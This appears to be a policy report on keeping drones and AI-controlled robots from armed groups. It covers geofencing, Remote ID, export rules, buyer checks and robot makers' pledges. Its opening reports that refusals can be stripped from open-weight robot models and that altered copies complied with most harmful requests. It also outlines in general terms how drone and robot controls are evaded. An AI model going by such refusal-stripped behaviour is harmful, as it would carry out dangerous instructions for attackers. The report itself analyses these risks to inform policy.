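People can remove the refusals from open-weight models, and altered copies circulate publicly. Two such copies in the benchmark's pilot complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Robot models will have the same problem if their developers start training them to refuse. Hadley wants developers to test, before publishing a model, whether its safeguards can be removed. If they can and the model is highly capable, Hadley wants developers to consider a controlled release or none at all. A model that loses its useful abilities along with its refusals would be a better solution, but no developer of open models has convincingly demonstrated one.

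Training models to refuse dangerous instructions is still worth doing for robots in homes and workplaces, where most such instructions will come from careless owners, children or pranksters. But an armed group with a downloaded copy could remove the refusals, use a copy that someone else has altered, or choose one of the many models that were never trained to refuse.

### Does the law reach published weights?

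One publisher's caution achieves little if others don't follow, which is an argument for rules that bind all of them. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models, and a model that performs many tasks on many robots might qualify. But a developer who publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence escapes much of the required documentation unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, or unit of training data. A model with Praxis-1's 27 billion parameters would therefore cross the line after about

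10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 27 billion) ≈ 62 trillion tokens

Today's open robot models probably fall well short of that. The duties that still apply to them cover copyright and a summary of the training data, and neither would keep a model from an armed group. CFG warns that closed models could face rigorous scrutiny while equally capable open ones face very little.

American export rules do little more to limit misuse, although NVIDIA's older licence requires users to obey them. They generally exempt software and technology that the owner has made public. A rule issued in January 2025 would have controlled exports of the most advanced models' weights, but it exempted open models, and the government announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw it. Sanctions law still forbids companies to deal with listed terrorist groups, but it is hard to apply to anonymous downloads.

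American policy on open weights has been permissive. In 2024 the telecommunications agency NTIA advised the government to monitor the risks of open weights rather than restrict their release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to set up a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release and a classified process for measuring their cyber abilities, according to CTC Sentinel. The government's testing agreements with the major laboratories cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Hadley complains that these arrangements have no separate category for terrorism, and they don't seem to have one for robot control either.

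Even a strict American or European law would not prevent Xiaomi or Unitree from publishing a model in China. Hadley would therefore extend duties beyond developers to the websites that host models and the companies that run them for customers, which could at least check who is using altered models on a large scale. Such checks would not affect a group that runs a model on its own computer. For robots, the duties could also extend to manufacturers that sell them with a model already installed, because the group still has to get the robot from someone.

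## Did limits built into drones by their makers stop armed groups?

These limits apparently did not stop armed groups. In February 2017 DJI used software to block its drones from flying in parts of Iraq and Syria, but the Islamic State kept bombing with drones for months. DJI was open about having designed the limits for customers who wanted to obey the rules. Similar limits might be more effective in robots, because an open model needs a machine to control, and the machine's maker may still have some power over it.

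### How geofencing worked

Geofencing is software that stops a drone from flying in areas its manufacturer has marked as no-fly zones. DJI introduced it voluntarily in 2013, when few countries had detailed rules for small drones. The drone compared its satellite position with a map of these zones (Fortune, 2015). A drone inside a zone would not take off, and one that reached the edge slowed down and hovered, according to Hunterbrook Media's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*. A drone that got in anyway landed by itself.

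Many zones were less strict. *DJI GeoFences Parts of Iraq and Syria After Isis Attacks* (Murison, 2017) describes some that a pilot could enter after reading a warning and others that required permission through a DJI account. Only the most sensitive places, such as military bases, allowed no exceptions. DJI staff reviewed requests for access, and a reply could take several days.

The system was meant to keep well-meaning pilots away from airports, prisons and government buildings. DJI also blocked its drones from flying in the Washington area in 2015, after one of its Phantoms crashed on the White House grounds.

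### Closing Iraq and Syria

DJI added the Iraqi and Syrian zones at the end of February 2017 without announcing them. Kevin Finisterre, a drone security researcher, made them public in late April. VICE's *Why Is Drone Manufacturer DJI Trying to Fight ISIS?* reports that DJI spokesman Adam Lisberg would not say whether a government had asked for them. But Rassler quotes a Sky report from early April that credits the US-led coalition with trying to close all of Mosul to commercial drones. If Sky was describing the same zones, a government was probably involved.

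Reports differ on how much of Mosul DJI closed to its drones. Engadget's *DJI grounded its drones in Iraq and Syria to lock out extremists* reports that two zones dated 27 February covered the whole city. sUAS News' *CNN journalist evades DJI GEO restrictions in Iraq* puts the closed area at only 2,297 metres around the airfield. If the smaller area is correct, most of the city stayed open, and the drone bombing there is little evidence of whether geofencing worked.

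Wherever the zones applied, they had no visible effect on the campaign. Rassler places the campaign's peak in the spring of 2017, after the zones took effect, and daily attacks near Raqqa continued into June. Hennigan (2017) reported in *Islamic State's Drone Operation Faltering, But U.S. Commanders See Broader Danger Ahead* that sightings had fallen sharply by September and that American officials credited air strikes. The zones may have prevented some flights, but nobody has published an estimate of how many.

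There were good reasons to expect these limits to do little. The Islamic State built some of its own aircraft, which DJI's software didn't control. New no-fly zones also took effect only on drones that had received the latest map. Rassler cites a report that the group had found ways around the restrictions but leaves open whether these methods worked.

About a week after the zones became public, sUAS News reported that the photojournalist Gabriel Chaim had flown a DJI drone inside them. CNN (2017) published the footage from west Mosul but doesn't mention the zones, and sUAS News' own low estimate of the closed area leaves some doubt about whether he was inside it. If he was, a group with workshops and engineers could presumably have done the same.

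A stricter limit would also have prevented filming like Chaim's. He had spent 20 days with Iraqi special forces, and his drone recorded destruction and fleeing families on a scale that he couldn't have captured from the ground. The Iraqi army was flying small drones too, mostly for reconnaissance, and a no-fly zone that nobody could bypass might have grounded some of them.

### Careless users and determined ones

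Lisberg told VICE that DJI had never designed geofencing as an enforcement mechanism. He said people who used its drones to do harm were "trying to defeat a system that was not designed to be undefeatable", and the company didn't want an arms race with them.

A careless pilot may not know there is an airport nearby. When the drone won't take off, the pilot learns about the rule and can easily fly somewhere else. A determined attacker already knows the flight is illegal and has a reason to spend days getting round the limit or to buy a different drone. A simple limit might stop someone who is determined but has little skill or time, which describes some lone attackers but not the Islamic State.

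Geofencing didn't reliably stop careless users either. On 9 January 2025 a small DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, although the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had restricted flights there and DJI's system was still in operation. The FAA now also tries to deter such pilots with faster penalties, though an insurgent would have no reason to care about a fine or suspension. Under a programme that FAA officials announced in April 2026, eligible first-time offenders can get a reduced penalty if they admit liability.

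The war in Ukraine exposed a different weakness. Both sides flew DJI drones, and the only limit the company offered would have affected both. In March 2022 Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked DJI to block drones in Ukraine bought and activated in Russia, Syria or Lebanon. DroneDJ's *What DJI said in response to Ukraine’s request to block Russians* (2022) prints the exchange. DJI replied that it had no data on users' locations unless they chose to submit it. It offered to geofence the whole country but warned that this would affect every DJI drone there, "no matter who is flying them", and might not stop all flights. According to South China Morning Post's *Ukraine calls on Chinese drone maker DJI to stop use by Russia*, DJI also told Fedorov it could not deactivate individual drones.

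### Why DJI removed its American no-fly zones

On 13 January 2025 DJI began replacing its no-fly zones in the United States with warnings. A pilot who approaches a restricted area now sees an alert based on the FAA's map and decides whether to continue. DJI (2025) said this put "control back in the hands of the drone operators", who are legally responsible for their flights. DJI had made the same change in Britain and several EU countries a year earlier.

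DJI gave further reasons in a second statement. No regulator had made geofencing compulsory in more than ten years, and DJI's map of the airspace around airports didn't always match the FAA's. Pilots who already had official permission still had to apply to DJI and wait for someone to unlock the zone, which could delay police and rescue teams. DJI also wrote that there was "no evidence of increased risk" in Europe, though it published no figures.

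DJI faced a possible US ban at the time, and it denied that politics had influenced the decision. The FAA confirmed to Hunterbrook Media that it does not require geofencing. Most of DJI's reasons make sense for honest pilots. The main loss is probably that careless pilots can now ignore a warning where the drone once refused to fly. The change matters little for armed groups, because the zones were never much of an obstacle to them.

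### What broadcast identification tells the authorities

DJI argued that another system, Remote ID, had made geofencing less necessary. Since March 2024, American rules have required most drones to broadcast an identification number, location and altitude, according to FLYING. The signal travels by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, and anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can pick it up. The rules exempt recreational drones under 0.55 pounds (about 250 grams), some home-built drones and flights in certain approved areas.

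Police can rarely find the pilot of a drone they see, and Remote ID addresses this problem. Los Angeles International Airport recorded 205 reports of drones between April 2016 and the time the rule was being drafted, and Defense Daily reports that the airport identified the operator in only one case. Police1's *FAA expands drone oversight and operational access for public safety agencies* describes a tool called DiSCVR, which now lets authorised agencies look up a drone in the FAA's registry. Checking a single signal used to take hours or days but now takes minutes to hours, according to Drone News Africa (2026).

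That is fast enough for an investigation but usually too slow to prevent an attack. An FPV drone flying at 160 kilometres an hour covers about 2.7 kilometres a minute. The police may also have no receiver. In 2024, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the local police forces it contacted knew little about Remote ID.

Officers who have located a drone still need the legal authority and equipment to stop it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026), the federal government set up a framework for state and local police to do this only on 1 July 2026, and the wireless industry's trade association is contesting a related ruling on jamming.

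A determined attacker could also fly a drone that doesn't broadcast, such as a home-built one. If nearly everyone else complied, the missing signal would be suspicious, but the authorities would need radar or cameras to detect the drone.

Manufacturers have their own systems for detecting drones. DJI's was AeroScope, whose receivers picked up a signal that all recent DJI drones sent out and that owners could not turn off. The signal could reveal the positions of both the drone and its pilot (Fortune, 2022). Fedorov accused Russia of using AeroScope to find Ukrainian drone pilots and attack them. An armed group that captured a receiver could use it against soldiers in the same way.

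### What if the limits had been stronger?

Geofencing existed from 2013, but for four years it had almost no effect on the war in Iraq and Syria. Suppose DJI had blocked flights in both countries in August 2014, when the Islamic State first showed a Phantom in a video. DJI had 70% of the consumer drone market in 2015, according to the Center for the Study of the Drone (2016), so the group would have had to get around the limit, switch brands or build more of its own aircraft. It would have lost some of the two and a half years it spent practising with DJI's drones, and regular bombing might have started later. But the group was only filming with drones in 2014, so DJI would have had to foresee the bombing. Other forces in Syria also had Phantoms, and rebels claimed to have shot down a government one in November 2013.

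If geofencing had been mandatory, the group could not simply have bought from a manufacturer that didn't use it. A common rule would also have kept honest makers from losing customers to competitors without geofencing. Lisberg was sure that DJI had lost customers who didn't want to be told where they could fly. But for the rule to work, most makers would have had to obey it everywhere they sold drones, including in countries with no such law. Someone would also have had to decide which war zones to close to drones and whose drones to exempt.

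A geofencing rule for home-built drones would have done very little to stop armed groups, because the builder chooses the flight software and anyone can change an open program such as ArduPilot. The rule would mainly have affected hobbyists willing to obey it.

If drones had broadcast identification from 2013, this would probably have hurt the Islamic State more than geofencing. With enough receivers around Mosul, the coalition could have located pilots while they were flying drones, and trained pilots were harder to replace than the drones. If every manufacturer had been required to include the broadcast, the group would have had to rely on home-built aircraft to avoid it, and those needed more skill. Extending the rule to home-built aircraft would have added little, because the group would have ignored it.

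Remote ID would have added less to the investigation of the group's suppliers. Conflict Armament Research could already trace some captured quadcopters to distributors, and a drone's ID number can lead to its buyer only if someone has recorded the buyer's name. The Dubai shop that sold one of them kept no record of its customers.

### How the robot makers' pledge has held up

In October 2022, before robot companies had built any limits comparable to those in drones, six of them pledged not to weaponise their general-purpose mobile robots or the software for them, and not to support others who did. The six were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. They were responding to a few people who had publicised "makeshift efforts" to arm commercially available robots.

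In the full letter, printed in Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022), the companies promised to review customers' plans "when possible" and to explore technical features that could reduce the risk. They did not object to existing technology that states use for defence and policing. The letter has no enforcement procedure, and the companies admitted that their commitment alone was not enough.

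The most public tests of the pledge have involved Unitree's robots. Two months before Unitree signed the pledge, a robot dog closely resembling its Go1 appeared with a rocket launcher at a Russian arms fair. The company could not trace the robot and blamed resellers, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese robotic dog maker Unitree distances itself from Russian report* (2022). In 2023 US Marines mounted a rocket launcher on a Go1 in an exercise. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers with a Unitree robot that fired a rifle. The company said it had no business relationship with any military-related party, and NZ Herald reported that nobody knew how the army had obtained the robot.

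Similar footage has kept appearing. Janes (2026) reported that at least five robots that looked identical to Unitree's B2 helped soldiers clear buildings in an Emirati and Azerbaijani exercise that ended in February 2026, but it didn't describe them as armed. TechRadar (2026) reported that an armed version of the AS2-W, one of Unitree's newest robots, later took part in a joint Chinese and Mongolian exercise.

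None of this proves that Unitree armed a robot or knowingly sold one for that purpose, but there is stronger evidence that it failed to review its customers. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and security risks, found at least eight university customers with licences for classified defence work. One of them, the North University of China, stated in documents from December 2022, two months after Unitree signed the pledge, that its purchase was for "weapon science and technology". The university may have bought through a reseller, but a check on the intended use should have caught this openly stated purpose.

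Reviewing every buyer would be difficult at Unitree's scale. Martina, a Reuters reporter, found that it sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025, or about 70 per working day. Its Go2 costs $1,600, while Boston Dynamics' Spot costs about $75,000, so Boston Dynamics can more easily afford to vet each customer. A Unitree manager told Sky News (2024), "We can't control how buyers use the dog after they buy it", but said the company was thinking about how to prohibit military use.

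These cases are indirect evidence about armed groups because they involve armies, which have many ways to get a robot and are partly exempt from the pledge. But a company that cannot tell how a robot reached an arms fair would probably not notice an insurgent group buying one through a reseller.

### Which limits survive an open model?

Besides making a promise, a maker could build three controls into its robots. Account activation prevents a robot from working until its owner registers it with the maker. Software signing restricts the robot's computer to programs that carry the maker's digital signature. Remote shutdown lets the maker disable a robot after selling it. Righetti and Boulanin recommend related safeguards for open robotics, including monitoring and anti-tampering mechanisms, which they describe as common in industries that make life-critical systems.

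Whether these controls keep working depends on how much of the maker's software the owner replaces. An open model usually computes where the robot should move, while the maker's controller still drives the motors, so any limits in that controller continue to apply.

| Limit | Open model added, maker's controller kept | Controller replaced, or robot built at home |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in the maker's own AI model | Lost, because the open model takes over | Lost |
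| Account activation | Survives | Lost |
| Remote shutdown | Survives while the robot can contact the maker | Lost |
| Signed software | Survives, but blocks the open model too if it covers every program | Can prevent replacement on a bought robot, but is absent from a home-built one |

Signed software is the strongest of the three limits because it keeps the owner from removing the other two, the activation check and the shutdown. If only the controller's software must be signed, the owner can still install any model, but if every program must be signed, the owner can run only models that the maker has approved. That would keep an unapproved copy of Praxis-1 off the robot, but it would also shut out the universities and hobbyists who buy robots to program them. Many of them would switch to a more open competitor, as some drone pilots did when DJI restricted where they could fly.

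A drone's activation record can be misleading. One of the Islamic State's quadcopters was apparently activated in Britain before it reached Tal Afar. If DJI had blocked drones according to where their owners activated them, as Fedorov later proposed, it would have treated this one as British.

A maker that can shut down robots remotely still has to know which ones to shut down. Another of the captured quadcopters came from a batch of 150 that the Dubai shop sold individually. Disabling the whole batch might have grounded several of the group's drones, along with every innocent customer's. Shutdown also requires a connection, which robots increasingly don't need for anything else. Unitree advertises an on-board computer for the AS2-W that performs 150 trillion operations a second, which may be enough to run a compact robot model without a distant server.

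The maker could require each robot to check in every few weeks and stop working if it didn't. This would hinder an armed group that had bought finished robots and lacked the skill to replace their software. It would also affect mines, farms and rescue teams in places without a reliable connection. A hacker or hostile government that gained control of the shutdown system could disable thousands of robots at once, including those in hospitals.

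None of the three controls can detect what a robot is being used for. The controller receives commands to move joints or wheels, and those commands look much the same whether the robot is carrying groceries or a bomb. The maker could act only after learning of the misuse from someone else, and by then the attack might be over.

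## Could controls on sales and parts do more?

Controls on sales could probably hinder armed groups more than no-fly software did, but mostly when a group buys in bulk or needs unusual parts. They do little to stop someone from buying a single camera drone in a shop. Among robots, controls would probably work better for humanoids, because Chinese companies make most of them, than for small drones and simple arms, which many suppliers sell and hobbyists can build themselves.

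### How long tracing takes

Investigators trace a captured drone by giving its serial number to the manufacturer and asking which distributor received it. They then ask that distributor who bought it, and continue from buyer to buyer until someone has no record. Conflict Armament Research traces only some of the equipment it documents, because tracing all of it would overburden the companies and governments that have to answer its requests.

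Investigators often cannot trace a drone far beyond its distributor. The organisation traced seven Islamic State quadcopters to distributors, but could not establish who bought five of them next. It traced the sixth to the Dubai shop with no customer records, and the seventh to an IT company in Baghdad, which denies buying it although the distributor's records list the sale.

Armed groups can also move drones faster than investigators can trace them. The drone from the Indian website reached Iraq soon after somebody activated it. By October 2017 Damien Spleeters, who led Conflict Armament Research's work in Iraq and Syria, could tell Rassler where nine drones had come from, but the bombing had almost stopped by then. The organisation's later investigation of the buyers took 18 months, according to HSToday. The findings appeared in December 2020, more than three years after the Islamic State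 lost Mosul.

Faster traces might have helped, because Spleeters found that the group's buyers returned to some of the same retailers over a long period. Police who learned of a shop in time could have watched it. Rassler suggests that manufacturers find cheap ways to make drones and their packaging easier to trace. This would save time at the start of the chain, but it wouldn't help when a shop keeps no records.

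None of the quadcopter traces is known to have led to an arrest. The clearest result came from tracing chemicals. An Istanbul distributor could not tell which customers had bought the batches that investigators found in Islamic State workshops, and it began recording sales by batch after the investigators contacted it. In May 2017, the United Arab Emirates also started requiring owners to register their drones, but there is no evidence that the Dubai case prompted this.

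Even without a serial number, investigators can identify who made a drone by comparing its parts with those of other drones, though they learn little about who bought it. FlightGlobal describes how Conflict Armament Research used this method to conclude that drones recovered in Ukraine were Iranian, comparing them with drones it had documented in the Middle East.

### What sellers could notice

Sellers are better placed to act early because they see an order before it ships. According to Rassler, the Islamic State's purchases through its British companies in 2014 and 2015 appear to have been legal, so the sellers had no rule to enforce and would have had to notice for themselves that something was odd.

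Conflict Armament Research lists warning signs such as a new customer placing an unusually large order, a delivery address near a war zone, or a payment from an unrelated company. The phone shop in Şanlıurfa that received drone parts showed several of these signs. It also ordered six tonnes of an industrial chemical that paint makers normally buy, from a distributor it never ordered from again. The distributor identified the sale as unusual only years later, when it reviewed its customer list for the investigators.

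Manufacturers usually can't see these signs, because they sell to distributors and don't know who the final customers are. Even if the major manufacturers had shared everything they knew, they might have missed the families on the Turkish border who received the goods. Rassler therefore proposes a system that would check purchase data from many sellers automatically, much as banks look for money laundering. A government agency or neutral organisation could do the checking for small firms.

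Such a system would need to combine several signs, because dishonest orders are rare. Suppose that dealers handle a million drone orders a year and that 50 are for armed groups (these numbers are invented). A check that flags 80% of the bad orders and 1% of the honest ones would flag 40 bad orders and about 10,000 honest ones, so only about one flagged order in 250 would be bad. If the system reacted only to several signs together, it might flag 40% of the bad orders and one honest order in 10,000. It would then flag 20 bad orders and about 100 honest ones. About one flagged order in six would be bad, and police could investigate that many orders.

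A buyer who pays cash for one quadcopter shows none of these signs. Conflict Armament Research suspects that the group spread its drone purchases across many shops partly because a bulk order would have required a large, traceable bank transfer. Checks on bulk orders would have encouraged it to keep buying this way, which takes more time and couriers.

Checks by resellers are more promising. A Singapore distributor estimated that it sold around 100 quadcopters a month to the Dubai company during the peak in late 2015 and 2016. It could have required the company to record its customers' names and the drones' serial numbers as a condition of sale. Customs officers were less likely to notice the quadcopters, because the manufacturer's shipping documents described those sent to Dubai as "digital cameras".

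### Arrests, sanctions and a closed border

Turkish police found the phone shop long before the sanctions authorities did. In July 2015, after four months of surveillance, they arrested its owner, two of his brothers and four other men on terrorism charges. One brother told Conflict Armament Research that he spent 17 months in prison and was released after producing sales records that cleared him.

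The US Treasury imposed sanctions in November 2019, four weeks after the shop's company dissolved, and seems to have chosen the wrong people. It listed two men with the same names as the owner and his brother, along with a company that one of them ran. Conflict Armament Research concluded from identity documents that the two men were a cousin and an uncle with no role in the shop. The cousin had changed his surname that July to avoid this confusion.

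Sanctions against a Lebanese drone distributor were quicker but also had limited effect. The Treasury listed the company in November 2015 for allegedly buying drones for Hezbollah, which its chief executive denied. According to its sales records, the company kept delivering to the Baghdad IT company until March 2016, and one drone from that series of deliveries reached the Islamic State. American sanctions mainly restrict people who deal with the United States, and these were Chinese drones sold by a Lebanese company to an Iraqi one.

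In *Islamic State terrorists used Nazi technology to produce devastating weapons*, Modern Ghana quotes Lewis, an author of the investigation, who thought it "quite possible" that the supply chains could have been disrupted much earlier if someone had identified the buyers sooner. His claim is more convincing for chemicals than for drones. In April 2015 journalists photographed porters carrying fertiliser that could be used in bombs across the border into Islamic State territory, and Turkish officials closed the crossing to it. In a captured report, the group's border office complained that the closure had blocked a delivery of 125 tonnes. Turkey then made sellers identify their customers and later suspended domestic sales.

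The closure hurt the group because it needed fertiliser by the lorryload, although smugglers may also have floated chemicals down a nearby river. A similar closure would probably do less to stop quadcopters, since a few dozen fit in the back of a van.

### China's export rules

China makes most consumer drones and many of the parts in home-built ones, so its export rules matter more than any other country's. It began requiring licences for many drones and drone parts in September 2023. The 2023 rules also forbade exporters to sell any civilian drone they knew was for terrorism or military use, but when an exporter sells to a distributor in Singapore or Dubai, both may be unaware of how the drone will be used.

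The newest version of China's drone export controls took effect on 18 November 2026. It covers software and technology as well as aircraft and parts, according to DIGITIMES's *China tightens drone export controls, extending restrictions to critical components, technologies* (2026). Chen (2026) gives the thresholds in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times.

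| Item | Rule since November 2026 | Where it matters for armed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that can fly out of the operator's sight for three hours or more | Export licence | Long-range attacks like those of the Houthis |
| Drone with 30 minutes to three hours of endurance that can handle strong gusts | Simpler certificate for each shipment | Larger quadcopters |
| Drone with less than 30 minutes of endurance | No control based on endurance | Most FPV drones, and the Phantoms of 2014 |
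| Autopilot specially designed for drones | Export licence | Home-built aircraft |
| Radio equipment that lets one ground station control more than ten drones | Export licence, if designed for controlled drones | Large launches with few operators |

The rules would therefore have missed the drones that the Islamic State relied on most. China deliberately loosened the procedure for mid-range drones because farms and power companies now use them routinely. The control on autopilots could matter more, since a home-built drone needs something to keep it stable, but its effect depends heavily on whether officials apply it to the cheap boards that hobbyists use.

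International lists leave a similar gap. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate export controls on dual-use goods, also starts its drone controls at 30 minutes of flight time. The Missile Technology Control Regime concentrates on aircraft that can fly at least 300 kilometres. China belongs to neither. The lists were written for states and their arms industries. They could slow a sponsor that wants engines for long-range drones, but they would not affect a group buying FPV drones.

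The record since 2023 is discouraging. Dozens of armed groups used drones for the first time in 2025, two years after the controls began. Nobody can know whether more would have done so without the controls, but a shortage of Chinese drones evidently didn't stop them from spreading to new groups.

China also uses these rules in trade disputes. In August 2026 it began reviewing every export of controlled drone items to the United States case by case. Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026) cites national security and non-proliferation as the reasons, while CNA's *China announces 'countermeasures' after US trade sanctions* (2026) presents the step as retaliation. Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026), which covers the October revision, quotes a promise to approve applications that meet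 the requirements. Because the licence system changes with relations between Beijing and Washington, it is an unreliable way to keep drones from insurgents in Mali.

### American limits on foreign drones

The United States restricts some imports through the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve most electronic devices before anyone can sell them there. In December 2025, the FCC added foreign-made drones and their critical parts to its Covered List, which bars new models from approval. It acted on the orders of national security agencies because it can't change the list on its own (FCC, 2025).

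The agencies cited misuse by malicious actors among their reasons, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), but many observers saw the rule as an effort to limit DJI. The rule soon proved too broad, and the FCC exempted drones cleared for the American military, those with at least 65% American components by cost, and later toy drones.

In July 2026 the FCC (2026) extended those military and American-content exemptions to January 2028. It also proposed a ban on importing or selling some foreign drones that it calls "military-grade". These would include drones that fly in swarms, carry thermal cameras or weigh 55 pounds (25 kilograms) or more. *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved* (Popa, 2026) notes that, unlike the original rule, the ban could cover models that the FCC had already approved. Current owners could keep flying their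 drones.

Sellers have reasons to disguise where a drone comes from. The FCC has started proceedings against Odyssey Robot, which it accuses of falsely claiming to make its drone in the United States. It also suspects several companies of selling DJI products under their own brands (Moon, 2026, *FCC plans to ban companies selling DJI products under other brands*).

None of this has much effect on the groups that use drones most, because they don't buy them in the United States. A lone attacker there might find fewer cheap models in shops after some years, but for now can still buy an approved, second-hand or American model.

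### When buyers switch to parts

A group that can't get finished drones can assemble its own. The Islamic State's shopping lists named HobbyKing, a large online shop for model aircraft, and gave prices to the cent, which suggests that its members were ordering parts from websites. According to GNET, drone manuals from the group's supporters now start with the basics, then cover individual parts and assembly, though the manuals it described did not yet explain how to use drones in an operation.

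Parts are harder to control than drones. Small motors, batteries and cameras also go into toys, tools and phones, so requiring a licence for each would burden whole industries. The autopilot is more specific to drones, but it is small and cheap, and other companies can copy open designs for it.

A group that builds its own drones instead of buying them needs people who can solder, configure the software and find faults, and it loses the reliability of a factory-made drone. A control on finished drones would therefore hinder a lone attacker more than a group with workshops.

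### Are robot bodies easier to control?

An open robot model is useless without a robot, and capable robots are still much scarcer than drones. China has about 85% of the humanoid market, according to CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products*. Manufacturers shipped roughly 13,000 humanoids in 2025, few enough that they could have recorded every buyer. Factories install more than half a million industrial arms a year, but those are heavy, usually bolted down, and of little use to an armed group.

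| Robot | Approximate price | How concentrated is the supply? |
|---|---|---|
| SO-101 hobby arm | €225 | Open design that people can partly print at home |
| Unitree Go2, four-legged | $1,600 | Unitree sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025 |
| Unitree G1, humanoid | $16,000 at its launch in 2024 | A handful of Chinese companies make most humanoids |
| ALOHA, two-armed research system | €21,000 | Published design built from standard parts |
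| Boston Dynamics Spot, four-legged | $75,000 | One manufacturer |

Humanoids are the best candidates for sales controls. A few companies could register each owner, ask resellers to do the same, and report orders with several warning signs. They would need to start soon, while there are few second-hand machines. Unitree's four-legged robots are already harder to control, since the company has been unable to explain how some reached arms fairs and armies.

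Some parts also come from a small number of suppliers. Japan's Harmonic Drive Systems has long led the market for the compact precision gears in many robot joints, but Chinese companies now make them too, and cheaper robots often use simpler gears. Computing hardware is a poor target for controls because many open models run on an ordinary gaming graphics card.

The United States has already restricted some robots for other reasons. On 28 July 2026 the FCC (2026) stopped approving new foreign-made models of mobile robots, citing hacking, surveillance and dependence on foreign suppliers. The rule covers networked robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) and can navigate at least partly by themselves. Fixed industrial arms are exempt, and shops can still sell models that the FCC has already approved. Unitree stressed in a share prospectus that these include its main products, according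 to Ma (2026) in *China’s Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*.

A rule meant to prevent misuse would track each robot to its final buyer in any country, whereas the American rule depends only on where the robot was made. Under it, an American-made humanoid can be sold without any check on the buyer, and a Chinese one barred from the United States can go to a dealer in a country with no rules.

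Falling prices would weaken any control. Unitree already finds it harder to vet customers than Boston Dynamics does, and a robot at the price of a Phantom would probably be sold through shops that know nothing about the buyer. More manufacturers would then enter the market, and some would skip buyer checks to win customers. Home-built humanoids would take longer to matter than home-built drones did, because walking machines have many more joints that can fail. But a group could instead install a model on a remote-controlled vehicle or a drone, and a register of humanoids would include neither.

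Controls on robot bodies are workable today only for humanoids and the more expensive four-legged robots, which armed groups have little use for yet. These controls would be worth having if they imposed little burden, mainly because they could be in place before the machines become useful to armed groups.

### Who would bear the cost

Farmers would lose a lot under the American proposals. One proposal would stop further imports and sales of drones from nine companies, including the agricultural drone maker XAG, according to sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026). The "military-grade" category includes drones that can spray pesticides, thermal cameras that rescue teams use to find missing people, and laser scanners that surveyors use for mapping. American manufacturers gain from the restrictions, which the FCC credits with more than $4 billion of new investment in American drone production.

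Robotics researchers often buy Unitree's machines because they are cheap. Ma quotes Chinese analysts who expect the American limits to slow research in the United States. The analysts have an obvious interest in saying so, but a university with a budget for ten robots at $1,600 each can't afford a $75,000 one.

Poorer countries could suffer most from worldwide checks on buyers, because several of the warning signs are common in ordinary life near a war. A clinic in northern Nigeria might place a first order, ask for delivery to a dangerous region and have a foreign charity pay. A dealer who wanted to avoid trouble would refuse the sale, and the clinic would have nobody to appeal to. Conflict Armament Research says that no warning sign proves wrongdoing, and the case of the cousin on the American sanctions list shows how much harm a mistaken match can do.

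### Would the money do more at likely targets?

Governments have mostly spent on defences. Rassler notes that American investment in stopping drones is well publicised, but nobody outside government knows how much was spent on finding the Islamic State's suppliers. He wants more invested in finding suppliers. Spleeters warned that unless someone dealt with the sources of the group's equipment, countries would be stuck in a "continuous cycle" of attacking its latest inventions.

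The case for defences is that they don't depend on knowing where a drone came from. A net over a prison yard or a shelter at an army camp works against both shop-bought and home-built drones. It also works against groups that already have drones, which export rules can't take back. The sites at risk pay for these defences, whereas sales controls would burden every farmer who wants a crop-spraying drone.

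Many exposed places still have no defences. In West Africa, where defenders rarely try to stop drones, even simple measures at the most threatened bases might force attackers to use methods that take more skill. Governments could start with these measures without waiting for an agreement with China.

A government can't put nets over every village, market and road. Attackers who find a base well defended can turn to civilians, who are usually easier targets. Equipment that detects and jams drones is expensive, needs trained staff and goes out of date as drones come to rely less on radio.

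On current evidence, most new money for protection against small drones should probably go to defending likely targets, with much less for tracing drones and checking resellers. Tracing is comparatively cheap, and a few investigators with a list of serial numbers learned more about the Islamic State's drone supply than anyone learned through export rules. Supply controls deserve a larger share of the money for long-range drones, because fewer companies make the engines and other parts these drones need, and a single one can reach far more places than any country can defend.
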